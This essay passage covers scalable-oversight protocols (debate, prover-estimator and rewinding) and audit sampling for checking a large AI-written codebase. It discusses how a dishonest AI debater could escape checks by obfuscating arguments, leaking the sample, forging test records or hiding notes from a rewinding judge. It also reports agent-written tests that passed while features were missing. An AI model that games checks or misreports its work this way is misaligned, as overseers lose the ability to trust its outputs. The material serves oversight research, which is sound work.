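Another approach, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), does not require Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one the judge can decide. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses points if she has it wrong. She can also gain points when his estimates in one round contradict those in the round before.

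Suppose Alice offers 20 sub-claims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 95% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so she can show only that Bob was off by five percentage points, and she gains almost nothing. If Bob had to name the false sub-claim, he would guess wrong 19 times out of 20.

Bob could use the same vagueness against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's claim requires 100 sub-claims to be true, and they all are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that her claim is certainly wrong, but it also gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true. That is only one percentage point from the truth, so Alice has nothing substantial to attack.

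Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each answer with probability at most x changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ times x. (This ρ is unrelated to the intraclass correlation for functions in the same file.) The argument with 100 necessary sub-claims has a ρ of 100. If Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did, ρ is only 4. To make the majority disappear for certain, Bob would have to give each favourable study at least a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice could easily attack an error of that size.

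The first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Under the corrected definition, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim is guaranteed a minimum average score, however powerful Bob is. If she often answers the main question incorrectly, a Bob who can use somewhat more computation than she does can keep her average score below that minimum. If Alice's argument is correct but unstable, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

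The protocol would be hard to apply directly to the codebase. Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers in a round, so his work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims. With 12,000 functions in one round, there are 2^12,000 combinations, so Alice would have to present the codebase a few pieces at a time. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, which makes it more useful for training than for settling a single dispute.

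### How many answers would have to be false?

Li and colleagues handle the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol whose guarantee covers each individual question. Three of the four researchers are the ones who found and fixed the error in the earlier theorem. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. She loses if her labels don't imply her claim.
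2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to false labels. Alice loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit.
3. Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. If the judge can decide that sub-claim, the judge does so, and Alice wins if her label is correct. Otherwise she breaks it down further and the process repeats.

The measure in step 2 is called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of labels, and it is sensitive if reversing all of them at once would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each label i a weight tᵢ by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

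minimise Σ tᵢ, with every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the corrected stability condition. Bob then draws label i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

Bob can use these probabilities without knowing which labels are false. If Alice's claim is false, her false labels form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob draws one of its labels with probability at least 1/ρ.

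The table applies the calculation to Li and colleagues' example of published papers that support Alice's assumption, with 99 papers in all.

| Alice's claim and labels | Fewest false labels if the claim is false | ρ | Chance of catching her per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support her, and she labels 66 as supportive | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Most papers support her, and she labels 50 as supportive | 1 of 50 | 50 | at least 2% |
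| All 99 papers support her | 1 of 99 | 99 | at least 1% |

For the first row, Li and colleagues give round figures of 4 and one in four, which are exact when Alice labels exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers as supportive. Checking ten random papers would expose a false claim more than 95% of the time. In the second row, one false label would overturn the majority, so Bob has to check all 50 papers to be certain. The claim in the third row requires every part to be true, and a claim of this kind with n parts has a sensitivity of n.

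"No function is defective" is a claim of that kind, with a sensitivity of 12,000. An ordinary debate suits it well, but if Bob can't find a defect by searching, he is unlikely to find one by sampling at random.

If a sub-claim needs breaking down again, the chances of catching the error at each level are multiplied together. With a ρ of 4 at each of three levels, one run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³, or one in 64. About 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. If Alice offered 99 sub-claims at each level, checking all of them would take 970,299 rulings.

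Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if her argument is stable enough and her labels are all correct. In the prover-estimator protocol, by contrast, Bob's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train because it avoids this dependence, though they have not tested it on AI systems.

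### Why no cleverer protocol does much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches their protocol. The bound applies even to a checker who sees Alice's entire argument, has an honest Bob to help, and may choose each question for the judge after hearing the previous rulings. If the checker asks for m rulings about an argument with d levels, there is always a sensitive block that the checker looks into with probability at most m/ρ^d. If the labels in that block were false, Alice's claim would also be false, and the checker would usually miss the error. To be right at least 95% of the time in every case, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d rulings.

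The proof treats the judge as a black box, so the checker can ask for rulings but can't see how the judge reaches them. Some famous results on checking computations avoid this kind of limit by examining the rule that produces the answers, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment. The lower bound also doesn't rule out a Bob who does better because he has good prior knowledge of where the false labels are. An experienced reviewer who knows which modules are usually buggy could find the false labels with fewer rulings than random checking would need, but the judge would then depend on the reviewer's skill again.

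### Labelling all 12,000 functions

Suppose Alice labels every function sound or defective before the draw, and admits that 120 are defective. Her claim that at most 240 are defective is false only if there are at least 241. At least 121 of the 11,880 functions she called sound would then have to be defective. Any 121 of those labels form a sensitive block, so Bob gives each of the 11,880 labels a weight of 1/121. The total is

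ρ = 11,880 / 121 ≈ 98.

The 120 functions that Alice admitted get no weight, since discovering that one of them is sound would only help her. Each draw therefore has about a 1% chance of exposing a false claim. If the judge finds no false label in about 290 draws, the judge can accept the claim with 95% confidence. The lower bound implies that any other method with the same reliability would need at least 88 rulings.

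The number of draws depends heavily on how many defects Alice admits.

| Defects Alice admits | False labels needed to break the 2% limit | ρ | Draws for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 241 of 12,000 | 50 | about 150 |
| 120 | 121 of 11,880 | 98 | about 290 |
| 200 | 41 of 11,800 | 288 | about 830 |
| 239 | 2 of 11,761 | about 5,900 | about 9,100 |

The first row is practically the same as the ordinary test that allows no defects in the sample. In the last row, Alice has room for only one mistake, and the judge would have to examine more than three-quarters of the codebase to be 95% sure that she has not made two.

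Alice and Bob would have to agree on a limit for ρ in advance. If the limit were 100, Alice could admit at most 122 defects. If her codebase had 200, she would lose even though her claim was true and she had labelled every function correctly. They could prevent this by raising the limit to 300, but the judge would then have to examine nearly three times as many functions.

How Alice breaks down her claim also affects how sensitive it is to mistakes. In the halving procedure, a step fails if either half exceeds its allowance, so each level has a ρ of 2. Over fourteen levels, ρ^d is 2^14, or 16,384, which is more than the number of functions. A single count over the whole list is much less sensitive, because Alice's unused allowance can cover a mistake anywhere in the codebase.

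### From estimating a rate to catching a lie

Labels help most when the two sides' rates are close. Without labels, the judge needs to sample about 3,700 functions if Alice claims a 1% defect rate and Bob claims 1.5%, because the sample will contain defects whoever is right, and the judge has to decide whether there are slightly too many for a 1% rate.

When Alice labels each function, she admits 120 defects, and the judge draws only from the 11,880 functions she called sound. None of these is defective if every label is correct, but at least 60 are if Bob is right that the codebase has at least 180 defects. The judge has to distinguish a defect rate of zero from one of 0.5%, and finding one false label is enough to decide. This takes about 590 draws, or 98 hours at ten minutes each, compared with more than 600 hours without labels.

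Halving the margin roughly doubles the required sample when labels are available, but quadruples it when they are not. Election officials get the same reduction in sample size in a comparison audit, where the vote-counting machine has in effect labelled every ballot.

### What the labels cost an honest debater

The guarantee that an honest Alice always wins assumes that she labels everything correctly. Suppose she makes a small number of mistakes, and one in every thousand functions she calls sound is in fact defective. She has then missed about 12 defects, and the true rate is 1.1%, much closer to her 1% than to Bob's 1.5%. The chance that 590 draws include at least one of her mistakes is

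1 − 0.999^590 ≈ 45%.

She would lose almost half of such tests even though she was honest and nearly right. In the 290-draw test of the 2% limit, she would lose about a quarter of the time. A mistaken ruling by the judge could also make her lose.

The obvious remedy is to allow a few false labels. The judge would then have to distinguish a 0.1% rate of false labels from a 0.5% rate, with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction. This takes roughly 1,800 draws, of which up to four may have false labels. That is three times as many draws as before, but about half as many as the judge would need without labels. If Alice made mistakes more often, the advantage of using labels would shrink further.

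Alice could also protect herself by labelling every doubtful function defective. Bob never draws from the functions she admits, so he can't punish her for being too cautious. But each extra admission uses up some of her allowance. If she admitted 180 defects instead of the actual 120 in the dispute over the 2% limit, the judge would need about 580 draws, twice as many as before.

Labelling doesn't help an Alice who knows the defect rate but not which functions are defective. If 120 functions were defective and she labelled 120 at random, she would typically find only one of them. About 119 would remain among the functions she called sound, and a 290-draw test would reject her claim about 95% of the time, even though it was true. She would be better off with an ordinary sample that allows some defects. Requiring labels makes sense only if there is evidence that Alice can produce accurate ones,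 for instance from the test with planted bugs.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Once Alice has labelled everything, Bob mainly draws a random sample, which the judge could do alone. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can check certain computations with the help of a single AI system that may be dishonest. The computation has to be robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a share ε of the answers it relies on are wrong.

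In their most efficient protocol for such computations, the system first commits to all its answers with a hash tree, which produces a short cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change. It then proves that these answers lead to the result it stated. The judge picks 2/ε of the answers at random and checks them. If more than a fraction ε of all the answers are wrong, the chance that the judge's sample contains none of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always less than 14%. Repeating the procedure reduces this chance.

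With 120 admitted defects and a limit of 240, Alice's claim would still hold if any 120 of the 12,000 labels were false, so ε is 1%. The judge would check 200 functions, or about 300 for 95% confidence. The larger number is close to the 290 draws in Li and colleagues' protocol, as expected, because they point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every label gets the same weight. Their protocol can also handle claims in which some parts matter more than others.

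Chen and colleagues' definition, however, is too strict for Alice's claim. It requires the computation to be robust for every possible input, and a count with a fixed limit isn't, because a codebase with exactly 240 defects is one label away from a different verdict. Their most efficient protocol also relies on cryptography, so it is secure only against a system with limited computing power. They also have versions that are secure against a system with unlimited computing power, but these take the judge more time and many more rounds.

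As Chen and colleagues explain, earlier work proved that no efficient method can check every computation that is not robust, because the result may depend on every single answer. Their own protocol needs only one query and no robustness, but it works only if the answers follow a mathematical pattern called a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into that form, but nobody has shown that human rulings on whether a function is defective can be.

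*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with restoring a saved state, which is possible only because the system is a computer program. The judge saves the system's state after it has settled on its answers and restores that state before each question, so the system has no record of earlier questions and can't adapt its replies to them. Barnes and Christiano question saved copies of a debater for a similar reason. The method fails if the system can store notes anywhere that the judge does not also reset. The computation needs to be robust only for the input in question, so a codebase with 120 admitted defects would qualify.

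Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. In each computation, a small classifier received many random sets of six pixels from one image and decided for each set whether it came from a particular digit. The majority answer was the result. The number of sets ranged from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26). A program acting as the judge needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, whatever the size of the computation. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

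The number of queries stayed the same because the majorities were large. At every size, about 30% of the classifier's answers would have had to change to reverse a typical result. Alice's claim allows only 1%, so the same level of certainty would take about 2,800 rulings.

The test was also easy in other ways. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the classifier's majority was correct and reasonably large. The program acting as judge saved time over running the whole computation only when there were more than about seven million sets of pixels, though this threshold would have been much lower if each query had taken as long as a human ruling. For the largest computations, the AI system's side took about 60 times as long to produce the proof as to run the computation directly. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could have estimated these majorities with about as many queries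 and without an AI system's help. Their protocol becomes necessary when a computation does more with the answers than count them, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

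## What if a few defects, or the way the parts fit together, decide whether the artifact works?

Alice and Bob can now test a claim about how many functions are defective, with or without labels. But a misspelt error message counts as much as a fault that deletes every customer's records, and anyone who relies on the codebase would care far more about the deleted records. They would also want to know whether functions that work individually also work together.

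### One fatal function among 12,000

Suppose 100 functions have minor bugs, and one more has a fault that makes the whole codebase unusable. The defect rate is about 0.8%, so Alice's claim of at most 2% is true. A random sample of n functions includes any particular function with probability n/12,000, so a sample of 400 includes the fatal one only 3.3% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the judge would have to spend 1,900 hours examining 11,400 functions. Even if the sample of 400 included the fatal function, it would count as only one of the 12 defects the rules allow, and Alice would probably still win.

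Random sampling works better when there are several critical defects to find.

| Critical defects in the codebase | Chance that 400 random functions include at least one | Functions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 11,400 |
| 2 | 6.6% | about 9,300 |
| 5 | 16% | about 5,400 |
| 12 | 33% | about 2,650 |
| 60 | 87% | about 580 |

Auditors use this kind of search, called discovery sampling, to look for fraud. They stop at the first error and may then review the whole population. According to GAO's table, if only one of 500 records has an error, auditors must check 475 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

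Finding one error in the sample doesn't prove that the error rate is at least as high as the rate the auditors set out to detect, although GAO's guide says it does. If only one of the 500 records is wrong, the true rate is 0.2%, but a sample of 225, designed to detect a rate of 1%, will include that record 45% of the time. An error is a good reason to look further, but the auditors need the longer review to establish the rate.

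### Critical defects as a separate class

Manufacturers check for critical defects more strictly than an ordinary sampling plan would. The US military standard *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (Department of Defense, 1963) divides defects into critical, major and minor. A critical defect is likely to endanger people who use or maintain the product, or to stop a major item such as an aircraft from performing its function. The buyer may require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects, and may reject a whole batch as soon as one is found.

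Under the same standard, suppliers have no right to knowingly deliver defective units, whatever defect rate the contract accepts. Alice's allowance of 240 defects should likewise not cover defects she knows about. Otherwise, she could know about the fatal function and say nothing, and her claim would still be true.

Vandenbemden (2026) traces the current international standard, ISO 2859-1, to this family of military standards. The new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), still makes special provision for critical classes. ISO's final draft (2025) sets a very small quality limit for the most serious class of failure. Such a limit helps when a factory delivers a series of batches, but even one defect in 12,000 may be too many for a single codebase.

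Another US standard, the Department of Defense's *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (*MIL-STD-1916*, 1996), puts more emphasis on prevention. It encourages suppliers to control their processes so that inspectors have fewer defects to catch. A contractor must normally either screen every unit automatically for critical defects or use a fail-safe manufacturing operation. Inspectors then use sampling to verify that the screening works. If a critical defect appears, the contractor has to hold back the affected units, correct the cause and screen every available unit.

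Alice and Bob could copy this by running automated tests on all 12,000 functions and having the judge check a sample of the results. This would work for failures that a machine can detect. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, then fuzz tested these and the human-written versions by feeding them random input. They found 24 distinct crashes and hangs, 19 in the human-written programs and five in the AI-written ones. But this kind of fuzz test detects only crashes and hangs, so it would miss a function that charges the wrong customer without crashing or hanging.

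### Looking where the danger should be

For defects that automated tests can't recognise, the judge has to examine functions directly, and it makes sense to concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose 300 of the 12,000 functions look dangerous because they handle payments, passwords or the deletion of data. The judge could sample these heavily as a separate stratum, or examine all 300. Or the judge could draw functions in proportion to the harm they could do, much as auditors select invoices by value. In the table, harm-weighted drawing gives each dangerous-looking function 20 points and every other function one point. Each method uses 400 examinations.

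| Method | Chance of examining the fatal function if it is among the 300 | Chance if it is among the other 11,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Strata: 200 from the 300, and 200 from the rest | 67% | 1.7% |
| Harm-weighted drawing | 45% | 2.3% |
| All of the 300, and 100 from the rest | 100% | 0.9% |

If there is an 80% chance that the fatal function is among the 300, examining all of them catches it about 80% of the time, up from 3.3%. But the 300 are 2.5% of the codebase. If the chance that the fatal function is among them is also 2.5%, all four methods catch it 3.3% of the time.

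Allocating the examinations differently would not avoid this. With 400 examinations, the functions' chances of being examined always add up to 400, so the average chance is 400/12,000, or 3.3%. Raising the chance for some functions lowers it for others, and at least one function must have a chance of 3.3% or less. If nobody knows which function is fatal, it could be one of those with a chance that low.

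The methods also rely on someone recognising which functions are dangerous before examining them. Shafique and colleagues describe a problem that such a person might easily have missed. An AI agent auditing the new version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, noticed that the program could print a server's replies directly on the user's screen. A malicious server could include control codes in its replies, and the user's terminal would run them as commands. A function that prints messages would probably get one point out of 20 for potential harm. The agent found the problem by thinking about how an attacker might use the program.

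The judge could test whether the list of 300 is complete by drawing 400 of the other functions and asking whether any belongs on it. If none does, the judge can be 95% confident that fewer than about 90 dangerous functions are missing from the list. That is useful, but a single missing function could contain the fatal fault.

Concentrating on dangerous functions also weakens the evidence about the overall defect rate. In the last row of the table, only 100 examinations cover 97.5% of the codebase. Even when the results are weighted correctly, the sample gives only about as much information about the rate as 105 functions drawn at random, and distinguishing a 2% defect rate from a 5% one takes 386. GAO says a good audit sample should represent the population, find as many errors as possible, cover the most valuable items and be hard for managers to predict, but acknowledges that no single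 sample can do all four equally well. Alice and Bob would do better to use the 400 random functions to estimate the rate and examine the 300 dangerous functions separately. Both would take at most 117 hours in total, or less if the judge examined only the functions Bob disputed.

### Letting Bob win with one critical defect

In a debate, Bob can also search the whole codebase. Alice could claim separately that at most 2% of the functions are defective and that none has a critical defect. Bob would win outright by showing the judge one critical defect, even in a function outside the sample. Random checks would do little to test the second claim, as with any claim that a single mistake can overturn.

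Alice and Bob would have to define "critical" carefully. The military definition relies on judgment and experience about what is likely to be hazardous, and Bob would argue that every small bug is hazardous because a critical defect would win him the debate immediately. It would be safer to define "critical" by a list of consequences, such as losing stored data, charging a customer the wrong amount or letting someone in without a password. Bob would then have to supply an input that produces one of them.

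He would also have to find the defect. In the audits that Shafique and colleagues describe, AI agents found many faults but often needed several attempts. One missing option in the text-search program grep survived four rounds of audit, the agents' own tests and the tests that came with the human-written version. In the text viewer less, one round fixed a failure to close files properly, the next found three more cases, and a later round found the last.

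Repeated searches help most when they are independent. If each search had a 50% chance of finding a particular defect, five independent searches would all miss it about 3% of the time. Five copies of the same AI system would probably miss many of the same defects, so the real figure would be higher. Planting critical bugs for Bob to find would give some idea of his ability, provided the planted bugs resemble the ones nobody has thought of, which is difficult to arrange. Bob's failure to report a bug is poor evidence that the codebase is safe if the fatal bug is of a type that neither he nor his testers would recognise.

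### Failures too rare to observe

The judge could also run the finished program and watch for failures instead of checking individual functions. Nobody needs to know where the dangerous faults are, because a fault anywhere in the code can cause a visible failure in use. But two papers published in 1993 explain why such tests can't establish that a very serious failure is rare enough.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement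 would take about 3.4 million years of running without a failure.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Aircraft fly so many hours that a fleet of 1,000 meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Engineers can try to shorten the test by repairing each bug as they find it and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Butler and Finelli find that testing can be practical for a system that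 receives only one input a day. If a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second and someone can check the answers that quickly, the expected test time is about 16 months.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and engineers repair them first, leaving those that rarely cause trouble. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such high dependability in a system with complex software. A mathematical proof can in principle cover every permitted input at once, but it establishes only that the code meets its specification.

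A fault that causes an error once in 5,000 years on one machine would appear about once a year if the program ran on 5,000 machines. AI developers have a similar problem when they test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test request by estimating the probability that it will produce a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of requests, and they used this trend to forecast harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

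This improves on counting passes and failures, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that users' requests will resemble the test requests. It would be hard to apply to Alice's codebase because an ordinary function usually returns the same result for the same input, whereas an AI model may answer the same request differently each time. The function's chance of failing on that input is therefore zero or one, so a passed test provides no evidence about whether the function would fail on a similar input.

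### When every step has to work

A low defect rate can also be misleading when no single defect is unusual. Suppose a plan has 200 steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that every step works is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

| Chance that a step is faulty | Chance that all 200 steps work |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
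| 0.026% | 95% |

If exactly 1% of the steps are faulty, the plan has two faulty steps and is certain to fail. A judge could therefore accept a true claim that at most 1% of the steps are faulty and approve a plan that can't work. To show by sampling that the chance of a fault is below 0.026%, the judge would have to check about 11,700 steps and find no faults. The plan has only 200 steps, so reading them all would be much easier, taking about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

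The 13% figure holds only if the steps fail independently. If the plan consisted of 50 blocks of four steps, and the steps in each block were either all sound or all faulty, the chance of success would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. Backups can help even more. If each step had a backup that failed independently 1% of the time, both would fail once in 10,000 times, and the plan would work 98% of the time.

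But backups often fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming that separately written versions of critical software fail independently. Shafique and colleagues found that the human-written and AI-written versions of grep both hung on search patterns with several plus signs in a row, because both used the same library to interpret them. A planner who offers two suppliers as backups for each other should check that they don't buy from the same factory.

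### Contradictions between sound parts

A scene in a novel may be fine alone but contradict another scene. If a character loses an arm in scene 40 and plays the piano with both hands in scene 210, a judge has to compare the two scenes to notice. A novel of 300 scenes has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If only one pair is contradictory, a random sample of 400 pairs has a 0.9% chance of including it, and a sample would need about 42,600 pairs to have a 95% chance.

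The judge could save time by comparing the scenes in a sample only with each other, but would then find the contradiction only if the sample included both conflicting scenes. If the judge reads 150 of the novel's 300 scenes, the chance of that is about one in four. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to read 293.

Some contradictions involve three scenes, any two of which are consistent. For example, a ship might leave on Monday in one scene and arrive on Tuesday in another, while in a third the voyage takes three days. There are about 4.5 million groups of three scenes, so drawing groups at random would almost never find such a contradiction. Following a randomly chosen character or object through the whole book would probably work better, because the judge would see every scene in which it appears.

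The choice of unit also changes the apparent defect rate. If only the later scene counts as defective, a single contradiction makes one scene in 300 defective, or 0.3%. As a share of pairs of scenes, it is 0.002%. Alice would prefer the smaller number, so she and Bob should choose the unit before they discuss rates. They should also consider how much work the unit takes to judge. To decide whether scene 210 contradicts an earlier one, the judge may need to know the previous 209.

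Ordinary debate handles this problem much better than sampling does. Bob can read the whole novel and quote the two conflicting passages, which the judge can compare in a few minutes. As with a fatal function, this works only if Bob finds the contradiction.

A codebase has the same problem on a larger scale, since 12,000 functions make about 72 million pairs. One function might return a price in cents while another expects dollars. If each follows its own specification, neither is defective under Alice and Bob's definition, so the program could charge customers a hundred times too much and still have a defect rate of zero.

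### A program that passed its tests

An audit sample could in principle include contradictory scenes or mismatched functions, because they are present in the artifact. A program may also fail because it lacks a function, and a sample drawn from a list of its functions can't include the missing one.

One of the programs in Shafique and colleagues' study was make, which follows a file of instructions to build other software from its source code. AI agents using the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked from make's published documentation to list its features, write tests for them, design the program and write the code. Agents that had not written the code then audited the program against the documentation and sent it back for repairs whenever they found a problem.

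The new version of make eventually passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 rounds of this audit, but it could still build little beyond a simple program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other software packages, including the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to repair.

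The agents had based their tests on the same documentation as the code. In the case of `less`, the program accepted eleven options that had no effect, and these were still there after four rounds of audit. A judge who treated each test as a unit would have calculated a failure rate of 0.3%, because 1,217 of the 1,221 tests passed. But some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

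The auditing agents reviewed whole programs instead of drawing random samples, so the study does not show how well sampling would have worked. They also found many real defects. After the repairs, the AI-written make had no failures in the fuzz tests, while the human-written version had one crash. Still, the agents overlooked missing features for more than 20 rounds even with access to all the code and documentation, so a judge who sees 400 separate functions is unlikely to notice that features are missing.

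Alice and Bob could partly solve this by making whole tasks their units. For make, the population might be all the software projects that its users want to build, and the claim might be that at most 5% of them fail. Each build uses many functions together, and a missing feature causes a failure even if nobody has listed that feature. The judge would only have to check whether the finished software works, without understanding the code. If 59 randomly chosen projects all built correctly, the judge could rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

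Shafique and colleagues could not draw such a conclusion from their 20 builds, because they chose the projects themselves and repaired make until it could build them. Even if 20 new projects were drawn at random and all built successfully, that would rule out only failure rates above 14%. A sample of tasks would also miss a fatal fault that affects one project in 10,000. Sampling tasks also requires tasks that the judge can run. A codebase can provide these, but a plan that people will carry out only once usually can't.

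## Who chooses the sample, and how can the choice be manipulated?

Random sampling protects Alice and Bob only if neither can interfere with the draw or the material being sampled. Alice wants the sample to look better than the codebase, and Bob wants it to look worse. Auditors have seen most of the possible tricks, and two scandals show how extreme the manipulation can be.

### Learning the sample early

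The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects US audit firms by selecting some of each firm's audits, using confidential criteria, and checking them for deficiencies. In its 2013 inspections of KPMG, one of the largest firms, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits. According to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, KPMG then hired a PCAOB official, who brought along the secret list of audits due for inspection in 2015.

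That list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files of all but two of the audits on it. Staff do not appear to have changed any of the files. They could only prepare better answers to the inspectors' questions.

In March 2016, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion leaked to KPMG the names of 13 clients whose audits were due for inspection. This time the files were still open, because firms had 45 days after issuing an audit report to finalise them. KPMG staff reviewed and revised the files of banks on the list. The inspectors then did not comment on how KPMG had checked general allowances for bad loans, an area they had often criticised. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten replacement banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days. It also paid $50 million in a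 settlement that covered both the leaks and cheating on internal exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

Alice could gain just as much from an early look. Suppose 1,200 of the 12,000 functions (10%) are defective. A random sample of 400 will contain about 40 of them. If Alice learns the sample in time, she can repair those 40 and get a perfect result, even though the defect rate of the whole codebase has fallen only to 9.7%. Bringing that rate down to 2% would take 960 repairs. The PCAOB relied on secrecy, which one resentful employee could break. If Alice and Bob freeze the codebase before they draw the sample, no sample exists to be leaked while Alice can still make repairs.

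### Making evidence to fit the sample

Freezing the code is not enough if Alice can still produce other evidence about it. Equity Funding, which sold life insurance and mutual funds, filed for bankruptcy in April 1973 after former and current employees revealed that much of its business did not exist. According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on the company's books at the end of 1972 was fictitious. When an auditor selected a fictitious policy, staff forged the policy, the application and the medical report, apparently only after the auditor had asked for them.

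The company also forbade auditors to write to policyholders for confirmation, supposedly because this would upset the salesmen. One accounting firm wrote to the salesmen instead, and 49 of its 66 letters came back with a confirmation (Robertson, 1973, *Those daring young con men of equity funding*). A participant in the fraud believed that the company had told its branch offices to confirm whatever the letters asked.

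Alice can defend a function that has no specification by offering old test results. If she can produce these after the sample is drawn, she has to forge them for at most 400 functions. She should therefore have to freeze the specifications and test records along with the code. She could still forge records before the freeze, but she would need them for every doubtful function in the codebase. Equity Funding set up an office to invent a file for each false policy, and its staff were far from finished when the scandal broke. An AI system could write thousands of plausible records much faster, so the judge should rerun tests wherever possible instead of trusting the records.

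### Freezing first and drawing afterwards

To freeze the material, Alice gives Bob and the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of all of it, so that they can detect any later change. Nobody draws the sample until she has done this. If both debaters trust the developer who runs the debate, the developer can make the draw. Otherwise the debaters can roll dice in public, as election officials do, or use a method from *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981). The paper's example is a divorced couple, also called Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. In the simplest version of the method, the couple proceed as follows.

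1. They agree on a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It must give a different result for every number and provide no clue to whether the number was even or odd.
2. Alice picks a secret number x and sends Bob f(x).
3. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd and tells her his guess.
4. Alice reveals x.
5. Bob computes f(x) and checks that it matches what she sent. The coin counts as heads if his guess was right and as tails if it was wrong.

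Sending f(x) commits Alice to x. She can't switch to another number after hearing Bob's guess, because no other number gives the same result. Bob can't work out x from f(x) before he guesses. The coin is fair as long as at least one of them chooses at random, whatever the other does.

Functions as secure as this may be hard to find or may not exist, so Blum's full protocol relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two large secret primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and tells Alice the product n. Alice picks x and sends the remainder of x² divided by n. If n is 7 × 11 = 77, for example, then 10, 32, 45 and 67 all give a remainder of 23. A quick calculation puts 10 and 67 in one group and 32 and 45 in another, and Bob guesses which group Alice's number belongs to. Even unlimited computing power would not help him, because the remainder fits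 both groups equally well. Alice can't switch groups unless she can factor n, because knowing a number from each group would reveal a factor. The difference between 45 and 10, for example, is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

With 128 such coin flips, Alice and Bob have a random seed, which a published program can turn into a list of 400 functions.

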